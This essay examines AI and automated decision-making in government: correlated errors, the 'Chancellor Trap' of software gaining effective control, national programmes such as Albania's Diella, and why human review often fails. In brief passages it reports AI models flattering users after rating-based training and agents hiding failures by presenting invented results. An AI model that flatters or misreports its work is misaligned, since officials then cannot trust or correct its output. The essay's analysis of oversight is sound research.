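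Telling the models not to decide when information was missing helped, but it made some of them too cautious. GPT-5.2 then recognised 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68%. A more structured method was right 89% of the time on both kinds of case. One copy of a model listed what the law required, another checked each requirement against the facts, and a third reviewed the result. The researchers did not give the questions to Colorado's own staff, so the experiment doesn't show whether the software would outperform them.

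Models have also done badly on broader legal tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The judges who marked their answers worried that the fluent writing would mislead inexperienced lawyers. Newer models are considerably better, but GPT-5's perfect score was on a single legal question for which the researchers supplied all the relevant law. Most officials also have to establish the facts and find the relevant law themselves.

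### Reasons and the right to be heard

Even a system that always reached the right result might treat people badly. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should decide because people decide so poorly. They consider this claim far too optimistic for decisions about people.

A comparison based only on accuracy leaves out the right to be heard. A hearing is useful because a claimant may supply a fact missing from the file. Many people also think the state owes a hearing to anyone it is about to harm, whether or not it changes the result. On this view, a perfectly accurate system would still wrong the people it refused without hearing them.

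According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), people accept judges' opinions because those opinions represent a principled route from legal sources to a conclusion. A language model can write a persuasive opinion without taking that route, so a well-written opinion doesn't prove that any legal reasoning produced it.

Human officials do not always give their real reasons either. American courts in trademark cases say they weigh as many as thirteen factors, but only two seem to affect the outcome, according to research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. In the car-accident experiment, most of the judges' opinions never mentioned the limit on compensation, although its effect seems to have influenced their decisions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that American law requires agencies to give their true reasons and forbids them to invent plausible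 ones afterwards. He would hold AI systems to a similar requirement. Judges and language models both often fail this test, so the objection is strongest where officials do explain themselves and answer questions.

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes people's tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally perform better. Evidence could change people's minds if they hold this preference because they overestimate human accuracy, but evidence about accuracy would not address their concern if they want a person who will listen to them.

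### Correlated errors

Human officials and an automated system can have the same average error rate but very different risks. Suppose 100 officials each decide one case, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Now suppose one automated system decides all 100 cases, with a 5% chance of a flaw that makes every decision wrong. Both produce five errors on average, but the automated system makes either no errors or 100.

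| | 100 independent officials | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that all 100 decisions are wrong | less than 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 5% |
| Standard deviation of the number of errors | 2.2 | 21.8 |

The system repeats the same mistake in many cases at once, so its errors are correlated. If each of *n* cases has a probability *p* of error, the variance of the number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the correlation between errors in any two cases. This correlation is 0 for the independent officials and 1 for the system. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from 2.2 to 7.2.

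Human officials' errors are partly correlated because officials share training, manuals and managers. Dutch officials did not need a computer to make the same error when they presumed whole groups of parents fraudulent. Software usually increases this correlation, and can do so across several ministries if they all rely on one model.

Posner and Saran also tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on the car-accident case. It followed the law 50% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges. But it was right every time under the looser standard and wrong every time under the firm rule, perhaps because it always favoured the law of the state where both people lived. In a court that used the firm rule, an applicant would have had some chance of a correct decision from a human judge but none from GPT-4.1.

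Correlated errors also weaken appeals. If an official wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants, and a second official with the same independent error rate hears every appeal, only 0.25% of eligible applicants are refused twice. If appeals go back to the same flawed system, the figure remains 5%. Thousands of simultaneous errors can also produce more appeals than a tribunal can hear.

Correlation is sometimes an advantage. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that when one of thousands of human adjudicators is biased, overturning a single decision does little to improve other decisions and may not even change how that adjudicator decides the next case. An agency that finds a flaw in a central system can correct it for everyone. It can also use the flaw to identify past victims, as Australia did when it refunded the Robodebt debts.

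This advantage depends on finding the flaw before it does irreversible harm, and on managers being willing to correct it. In the example of the 100 cases, an auditor who knew the right answer would discover the system's flaw by checking any one file. Most flaws affect fewer people and are harder to find. If a flaw affected one applicant in a hundred, the auditor would have to check about 300 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

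## What it means to transfer a decision to a machine

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, such as a minister's right to close a hospital. Someone can hold it without having effective control, which is practical power over the outcome. A minister who signs everything a trusted civil servant puts forward keeps the formal authority but leaves most of the control to the civil servant.

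A government can transfer control to a machine in the same way, without changing any law or announcing it. Staff start using software for the work that comes before a signature, and the person who signs decides less and less.

### From searching to deciding alone

Software can take over a decision in steps. Each step changes what an official has to do to reach a different result.

| Step | What the machine does | What an official must do to get a different result |
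|---|---|---|
| Searching and summarising | Selects documents and condenses them | Go back to the files |
| Ranking | Puts cases or options in order | Look further down the list |
| Drafting | Writes the text of the decision | Rewrite it |
| Recommending | Picks one option | Reject the advice and choose another |
| Deciding by default | Makes a choice that takes effect unless someone objects | Object before the deadline |
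| Deciding alone | Makes a choice that takes effect at once | Reverse it afterwards |

A machine can have more control at an early step of a decision than at a later one. Suppose a tax office ranks 100,000 returns by risk and has enough inspectors to audit 500. The ranking determines which 99,500 returns nobody audits, although no official signs a decision to leave them alone. A machine that recommends a decision at a later step has much less influence if staff reject half of its recommendations.

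Suppose a health minister must decide whether to close a rural hospital. The department has 400 documents on the subject. Software selects 20 of them, condenses these into two pages and drafts a letter announcing the closure. The minister reads the two pages and signs the letter.

The minister still has formal authority but may not have effective control. If the minister would also have signed an equally persuasive case from the software for keeping the hospital open, then the software determined the result. Effective control also depends on whether the minister could have found a reason to refuse. If a report on ambulance journey times was among the 380 documents left out, nothing in the two pages would have prompted the minister to ask for it.

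A minister might approve 99 out of 100 drafts written by software because the software follows the minister's policy closely, or because the minister never reads them. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the minister or the software is making the decisions. We can tell the two explanations apart only by looking at cases where a minister who knew the whole file would have decided differently from the draft.

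A department could test how often the machine's brief changes a minister's decision. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions of this kind a year, and the minister considers a random 40 of them twice, first using the machine's brief and later using one that staff prepared from the full file. If the minister changes the decision in 6 of the 40, the department would estimate that the choice of brief alters 15% of decisions, or 150 a year. The sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 300 a year. Briefs by two different civil servants would also sometimes lead to different decisions, so the department would need to measure that rate too before attributing the changes to the software.

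### The Chancellor Trap

In what Niu calls the "Chancellor Trap", a ruler keeps formal authority while effective control passes to whoever handles the ruler's information. The idea comes from imperial China, where emperors had the final word but could not see conditions across a vast territory or read every report themselves. Intermediaries could gain control by making dissent risky, routing information or drafting texts.

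People who tell a ruler an unwelcome truth may be punished for it. Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the Second Emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some stayed silent, some agreed with Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. According to the historian Sima Qian, Zhao Gao later had the officials who said "deer" prosecuted. The emperor could still give orders, but his officials had learned that it was dangerous to correct the chancellor.

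Niu compares this with how developers train language models. People rate a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If raters prefer agreement, the model learns to agree, even with a user who is wrong. A minister who asks whether a favoured policy will work may then get a confident yes.

The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao's officials flattered the chancellor out of fear, whereas a model trained in this way flatters the ruler directly, more like an ordinary courtier. A minister could reduce the problem by asking the model for the case against the policy. Niu proposes that every important output come with a counter-argument, and that the official record how they chose between the two. The studies of flattery that Niu cites date mainly from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about how current models behave.

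Routing means controlling which information reaches the ruler, and when. After the An Lushan Rebellion, Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. These messengers, who became the Commissioners for Privy Affairs, gradually gained the power to send some reports ahead and hold others back. This let them influence the emperor's decisions without forging anything. As Niu points out, if a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision.

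Software that answers questions from a department's files often does its own routing. It turns the question and each document into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. It then scores each document by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two such lists point in the same direction:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the list for the question and *d* the list for the document. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths. The language model receives only the documents with the highest scores.

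Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the risk. If the first number stands for money and the second for transport, a question about whether the hospital is worth its cost might be (1, 0). A financial report at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.99, while the report on ambulance journeys, at (0.3, 0.9), scores 0.32 and drops out. It drops out because it does not resemble the question, not because anyone suppressed it, yet it may be the best evidence on whether patients would die if the hospital closed.

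Newer AI agents can search repeatedly and read far more documents, so they are less likely to miss the ambulance report, but the minister still sees only what the agent passes on.

Control over drafting developed under the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. One person could not handle all the paperwork, and a new body, the Grand Secretariat, grew up to help. Its members wrote a proposed reply to each document on an attached slip, and only the emperor could approve it, in vermilion ink. An official history of the dynasty, which Niu quotes, records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected.

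The Ming emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to work out the problem and write his own reply. A fluent draft from a language model is also easier to approve than to reject, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the evidence is against it, makes rejection even less likely. The Ming case also suggests that abolishing an intermediary may not return control to the ruler, because somebody still has to do the work.

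Niu chose each of these episodes because it isolates one mechanism by which control can shift, so they cannot show how often rulers lose control in these ways.

### Fewer visible failures

If software and officials deal with problems before the public hears of them, a government could look safer than it is. Niu looked for signs of this in annual data from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu measured visible failure by whether a country had any entry that year in the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported harms involving AI. Niu measured digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the range and sophistication of a government's online services. The analysis compared each country with itself in other years, allowed for a steady trend over time and matched each year's incidents with the previous year's index.

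As a country's online services improved, it became less likely to have a recorded incident. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of having any incident that year. The number of incidents per million people had no clear relation to the index. Niu takes this to mean that digital administration affects whether failures become public at all, but not how many there are once they do. The lack of a clear relation could also be a sign that the main result is a coincidence.

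The statistical evidence is thin. The study has only 80 observations, and its main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method did give a significant result, but it could use only six of the ten countries, because the other four had an incident either every year or never and so showed no change to explain. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the annual figures contain less information than their number suggests.

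The measures are also a problem. The index covers online public services, which don't necessarily use AI. The database includes failures at private companies, which a ministry with good online services has no obvious way to hide.

Niu acknowledges that even a much larger study of this kind could not show whether an agency with few failures on the public record does little harm. Suppose two agencies each make 1,000 wrong decisions in a year. One finds and corrects 990 of them before they do any harm. The other corrects none, but its appeals process is so difficult that only 10 people reach a court or a journalist, so both agencies have 10 failures on the public record.

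Niu argues that history supports the more pessimistic reading, citing Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair, which both lasted for years in highly digital states. Robodebt is a poor example because it continued for nearly three years after newspapers had reported its false debts. Michigan's wrong fraud decisions that nobody had appealed are a better example. A review of old files uncovered them, and this kind of review can distinguish the two agencies because it does not depend on complaints.

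Niu proposes keeping a record of what the software left out when a decision rests on a machine's summary. The record would list the documents the software used, the ones it found but ranked too low, and the passages it cut for length, with a reason for each. An auditor could see whether the software regularly leaves reports on ambulance journeys out of briefs about hospitals. The record would not include documents the search never found, so auditors would still have to search some of the files themselves.

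### What governments have planned and what they have running

The clearest examples of software that decides alone are narrow programs that apply fixed rules, such as the one that enrols American children for free school lunches. Several governments now have much broader plans but have carried out only a small part of them.

The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its government sectors, services and processes to AI agents within two years. In August 2026 more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch the programme's strategic work (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). Seventeen partners have joined the effort (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*), and nine technology companies are helping to train more than 80,000 government employees (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic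 AI*). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for AI assistants and a shared technical platform called FedAI. It also reviewed plans for Mira, a personal assistant that the government intends to offer to all users of its services from March 2027.

These are mostly preparations and do not show how much work agents already do. Progress towards the target will also depend on what officials count. A department could move half of its processes to agents, starting with changes of address and appointment bookings, and still leave nearly every disputed decision to people.

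A federal decree-law in the UAE lets government bodies use AI to carry out their legal functions and make decisions without each separate law having to be amended, according to Al Amir in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. Under the decree-law, using AI does not count as transferring or delegating an agency's powers. AI systems may analyse and recommend, but they may not exercise discretionary powers, which leave a choice to the agency. Human oversight must match the risks and the system's degree of autonomy. People must be told if AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision that has legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object and ask for a review.

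The ban on giving AI discretionary powers keeps formal authority with officials. It does less to keep them in control, because an agency can follow every recommendation the AI makes. The ban also appears to let AI decide matters in which the law allows no choice, where errors can be just as harmful. Robodebt's debts were calculations, and no official had discretion over what a person had earned. The duty to tell people what part a machine played might have helped the scheme's victims more than the ban, since many never learned that the department had averaged their income.

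Albania's AI "minister" does much less than its title implies. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a digital avatar, as minister for artificial intelligence and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". The German broadcaster DW reports that Diella is technically still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence of an AI that makes decisions on its own.

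The government plans a larger role for Diella. The Albanian Council of Ministers says Diella will collect company information from more than 40 public registries, so that officials cannot tamper with the documents. According to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the software would also help to write tender specifications, set conditions for bidders and fix price limits. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official.

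That design does not let the machine decide, but drafting can still determine who wins a tender, because a condition that only one company meets settles the result before any bids arrive. Whoever configures the software could therefore gain some of the control that officials lose. Prosecutors are investigating tenders at the agency behind Diella, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. They had indicted nobody at the time of the report, and the tenders did not include Diella's own development.

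Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. The decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). The members argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a duty with no basis in the constitution or the law.

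On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. It held that using AI cannot change who exercises public power or who answers for it, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace such powers. The full statement appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026).

The members lost because the court found that it had no power to review the decrees. The disputed provisions applied only to the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law. The members could not bring a dispute about the powers of other institutions, because they were not a party to it and had not suffered directly from it. The court also could not examine whether Diella was eligible for office, because Diella held no office.

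The court published its reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it described the virtual minister, Diella, as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own. The constitutional rules on who may become a minister, and on what other positions a minister may hold, therefore do not apply to it. The court called Diella a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

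The ruling makes clear that Diella has no formal authority, but not who has effective control over tenders, because the case was about the decrees. The constitution restricts who can be a minister partly because ministers have influence, but under the ruling those restrictions do not apply to a program with similar influence, because it is a tool. Eight days after the court gave its reasons, Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second procurement assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

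Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities. People there already use a state-issued digital identity to log in to public services and sign documents. Agent identities could let computer systems record which agent took an action and for whom, which would help an auditor trace a mistake. The record would not prove that the person had understood or controlled what the agent did.

### When the law allows delegation

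Legislatures have long given power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo draws lessons from American administrative law for the narrower question of whether AI systems should help decide how society governs AI. Congress and the courts often cannot judge an expert agency's work, and the agency's aims may drift from theirs. Someone who relies on an advanced AI system may face the same problems.

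American law limits how Congress can delegate power to agencies. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of a power, though the Court has rarely struck down a law for lacking one. Congress must explicitly grant any power to decide questions of major economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, a practice it thought gave agencies too much freedom.

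Other requirements govern how an agency uses its power. It must usually invite public comments on a proposed rule, and these may contain local knowledge that the agency lacks. Courts then check that the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons for its choice, a test known as "hard look" review. A judge can apply this test without knowing whether the agency's technical conclusion is right.

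Caputo applies these ideas to setting the threshold at which developers must run full safety tests on an AI system. Given clear instructions, an AI could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. He suggests that people may want to keep making some choices largely themselves, including where to set the most critical risk thresholds.

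The same approach would change how the health minister uses software. Parliament might set the principle that every resident must be within 45 minutes of emergency care. The department would have to publish its plan to close the hospital, and residents could point out that the main road floods every winter. If the department closed the hospital anyway, it would have to explain why.

The limits on delegation work best when a legislature hands over power openly, which doesn't happen in the Chancellor Trap. The minister who signs the machine's letter has not legally delegated anything, and the UAE's decree-law explicitly states that using AI is not delegation. A rule about which powers a government may delegate hardly applies in such cases.

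The rules on evidence and reasons are more useful, because they apply to the decision whoever prepared it. But courts usually review the record that the agency compiled. If software compiled that record and left out the ambulance report, the court won't see the report unless an opponent of the closure finds it. Niu's list of excluded documents would help most in such a case.

Caputo accepts delegation, because a legislature that tried to do all the work of its agencies would have little time left to represent voters. He also thinks delegating to AI might be safer than delegating to human agencies, because researchers may learn to examine why a model acted as it did more closely than anyone can examine an official's motives. He describes his whole analysis as preliminary.

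### Advisers, clerks and machines

Rulers have always relied on advisers and clerks, so a minister who relies on software may not have lost any control. Before the department bought the software, a private secretary chose the 20 documents and a civil servant drafted the letter. If the software only took over control that those two held, the minister has as much as before.

Niu accepts part of this. Chinese emperors always governed through intermediaries, but only some found ways to check what they heard. Under the Qing dynasty, which followed the Ming, selected officials sent sealed reports directly to the emperor, who opened and answered them himself. A minister could similarly have a second AI system read all 400 documents and look for reasons to keep the hospital open. That would cost far less than a second team of civil servants, and it might give the minister more control than ministers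 had in the past.

Software also has an advantage over a clerk when something goes wrong, because an investigator can rerun it with different information, which isn't possible with a civil servant's memory. If the department has kept the same version of the model and a record of what went into it, the investigator can run the hospital brief again with the ambulance report included and see whether the recommendation changes.

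One advantage of human advisers is their variety. An emperor could compare reports from a general and a governor who disliked each other, whereas ministries that all use one model are exposed to the same errors. Adding a system from another developer would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

Human staff who know about a problem can also refuse an order, resign, talk to a journalist or give evidence to an inquiry. This does not always work, and it did not for Robodebt's frontline staff. A language model can flag a problem too, but the department decides who receives the warning.

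Ministers may hand more of a decision to a machine when they have more briefs to read. When people wrote every brief, the time it took them limited how many a minister received. A minister with two hours a day for paperwork can give 20 briefs six minutes each. If AI drafting raises the number to 60, each gets two minutes. That is long enough to read a two-page brief about a hospital, but not to ask about the documents it leaves out.

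## Whether human review keeps officials in charge

Human review means a person checks an automated recommendation or decision and has the power to change it. Governments often present it as the way to keep officials in charge of decisions that software prepares, and several legal systems now require it. Whether it works depends largely on how well people check a machine's work, which researchers can measure.

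### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention. The wording in The DPO Centre's *Article 22* does not extend this guarantee to decisions authorised by law, the exception governments are most likely to use. The authorising law must still contain suitable safeguards. These may include human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

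Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The British privacy regulator's guide to the UK's former version of the article, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, says that a solely automated process excludes any human influence on the outcome. An agency might therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every recommendation. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect most uses of AI to fall outside the article because a person plays some part in them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

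The EU's AI Act covers systems that leave the decision to a person as well as those that decide alone. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include some that help determine access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

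- understand what the system can and cannot do
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

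Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The start date was moved partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

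Canada's federal government issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

These laws are all based on the assumption that a person who can overrule a machine is still making the decision. Officials need that power to be in charge, but it gives them effective control only if they can tell when to use it.

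### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they fail in two ways. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests otherwise, and they make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that might struggle to defend letting an unreliable algorithm decide alone can justify using it by promising that an official will check it. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this a "loophole" that lets agencies avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

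When review fails, the official who did the checking may take the blame. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Dutch tax officials were in a similar position when they reviewed childcare benefit claims with high risk scores, because nobody told them what had produced the scores.

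Michigan's experience supports Green's first point, because staff involvement did not prevent thousands of unsupported fraud findings. His second point has weaker support. Australia and Michigan both introduced harmful systems that removed staff from most decisions, so neither government needed to promise human review to make its system acceptable.

Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of review they propose. The public should be able to examine this justification before the agency adopts the system.

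### Experiments on automation bias

In research published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias among Dutch officials. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, they compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had just made them alert to discrimination.

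The Dutch results suggest that officials do not trust an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. They do not show that officials reject bad advice, because an official who trusts both equally could still approve a wrong decision that either one recommended.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how people respond to wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

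Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages understate the effect of bad advice because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that the public made this switch in 18.2% of trials and cadets in 8.3%.

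Cadets also responded more sensibly than the public to information about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

These results are partly reassuring, because they suggest that suitable training could make people better at checking AI. But the survey could not show that training caused the difference. Language models had become widely used between the two surveys, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce, so the public had good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

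Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials they counted is about the same as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

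The experiment also lasted about 12 minutes, whereas an official may check recommendations all day for years. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A reviewer may therefore be least alert when the software has a good record.

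### When people and AI do worse together

Even attentive reviewers can make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues add that the losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination did best where the AI was no better than people, and adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better.

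An official can make better decisions with AI than without it and still make worse ones than the AI would alone. Suppose an official working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, the software in 90, and the two together in 86. The official gets six more cases right with the software's help, but the agency would make four fewer mistakes if it let the software decide alone. The official cannot tell exactly which ten cases the software got wrong, so some of the official's changes correct mistakes and others introduce new ones.

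If the same pattern holds for government decisions, human review will improve accuracy most while software is poor. As software improves, an agency that cares only about accuracy will have more reason to remove the reviewer. A legislature might still want officials to decide so that claimants can put their case to a person, but it could no longer justify this by saying that officials make fewer mistakes.

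### What 1,000 hours of review can achieve

Suppose a benefits agency handles 10,000 cases a month and officials spend six minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time staff. If 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong, there are 500 errors. Hurried reviewers who catch 30% of them correct 150 and miss 350. The agency spends nearly seven hours of staff time on each correction.

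Reviewers will also overturn some recommendations that were right. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 30%, reviewers add more errors than they remove if *f*, the share of correct recommendations they wrongly overturn, exceeds about 1.6%. An agency might accept the net increase if the new errors were small overpayments and the corrected ones were wrongful refusals.

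The agency could instead spend half an hour on each of 2,000 cases. Suppose reviewers with this much time catch 80% of the errors in those cases and, for simplicity, introduce none of their own.

| How the agency uses 1,000 hours | Errors in the cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on all 10,000 cases | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Thirty minutes on 2,000 random cases | 100 | 80 | 420 |
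| Thirty minutes on the 2,000 cases most likely to be wrong | 300 | 240 | 260 |

Careful review of fewer cases leaves the fewest errors, but only if the agency can predict where the errors are. The third row assumes that the 2,000 selected cases contain three-fifths of the errors. If the software selected the cases, it could miss decisions that were wrong but that it had rated with high confidence. The other 8,000 people would also receive a decision that no official had examined.

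More accurate software does not make the reviewer's job easier. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each case sees a wrong recommendation about every two hours. At 0.5%, that happens about once every 20 hours, after some 200 correct recommendations.

### How review could work

Defenders of human review can reply that an official who has six minutes to consider a finished recommendation is not doing a proper review. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, an agency cannot claim effective oversight just because an official approves every case.

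One remedy is for officials to record their own decision before they see the software's. This counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it leaves a record of every disagreement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose it, among other measures, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. But officials then have to do the whole job themselves, so the agency saves little time. It could limit this method to a random sample of cases and those with the most serious consequences.

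Reviewers also need enough time and the practical ability to use their authority. An official with the legal power to overrule the software may still avoid doing so if each override takes an hour to justify and managers count completed cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and not assigning reviews to people who benefit from an approval. They also recommend that staff regularly do the work without AI so that they keep the skill to judge its output.

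The AI Act deals with only some of this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Article 26 does require the agency using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, awareness of automation bias will not help reviewers much if they have no time to open the file.

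An agency also has to audit the cases in which reviewers agreed with the software. In the example of 10,000 cases, reviewers who overturned only the 150 errors they caught would have agreed with the software 9,850 times, and 350 of those decisions would be wrong. A careful audit of 200 randomly chosen agreements would find about seven of these errors. An audit of only the overturned decisions would find none, and the agency might conclude that its reviewers were excellent.

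Managers can test reviewers more directly by planting known errors, provided the test cases cannot affect a real claimant. If reviewers caught 30 out of 100, the agency would know that review was missing most mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that staff may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

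Reviewers who check cases one at a time can still miss a mistake in the rule that applies to all of them. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic of a Robodebt calculation would have approved it, because the department had divided the annual income correctly. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and can redesign the system. Someone responsible for systemic oversight at the Australian department could have asked why so many people with irregular work appeared to owe money.

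Evidence supports several of these measures individually, but much of it comes from outside government. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using many of them together but do not test the combination. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

### The strain from AI agents

AI agents make good review harder because they give reviewers much more to check. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to prepare each benefits decision, including searches, messages to employers and changes to records. A reviewer with six minutes has nine seconds for each step. If the agent asks permission before every step, the reviewer is likely to develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to the requests.

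Reviewers may then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents' reports can also hide failures, for example by presenting invented results. Much of this evidence comes from software development, and some from programmers' own accounts, so it is uncertain how far it applies to caseworkers.

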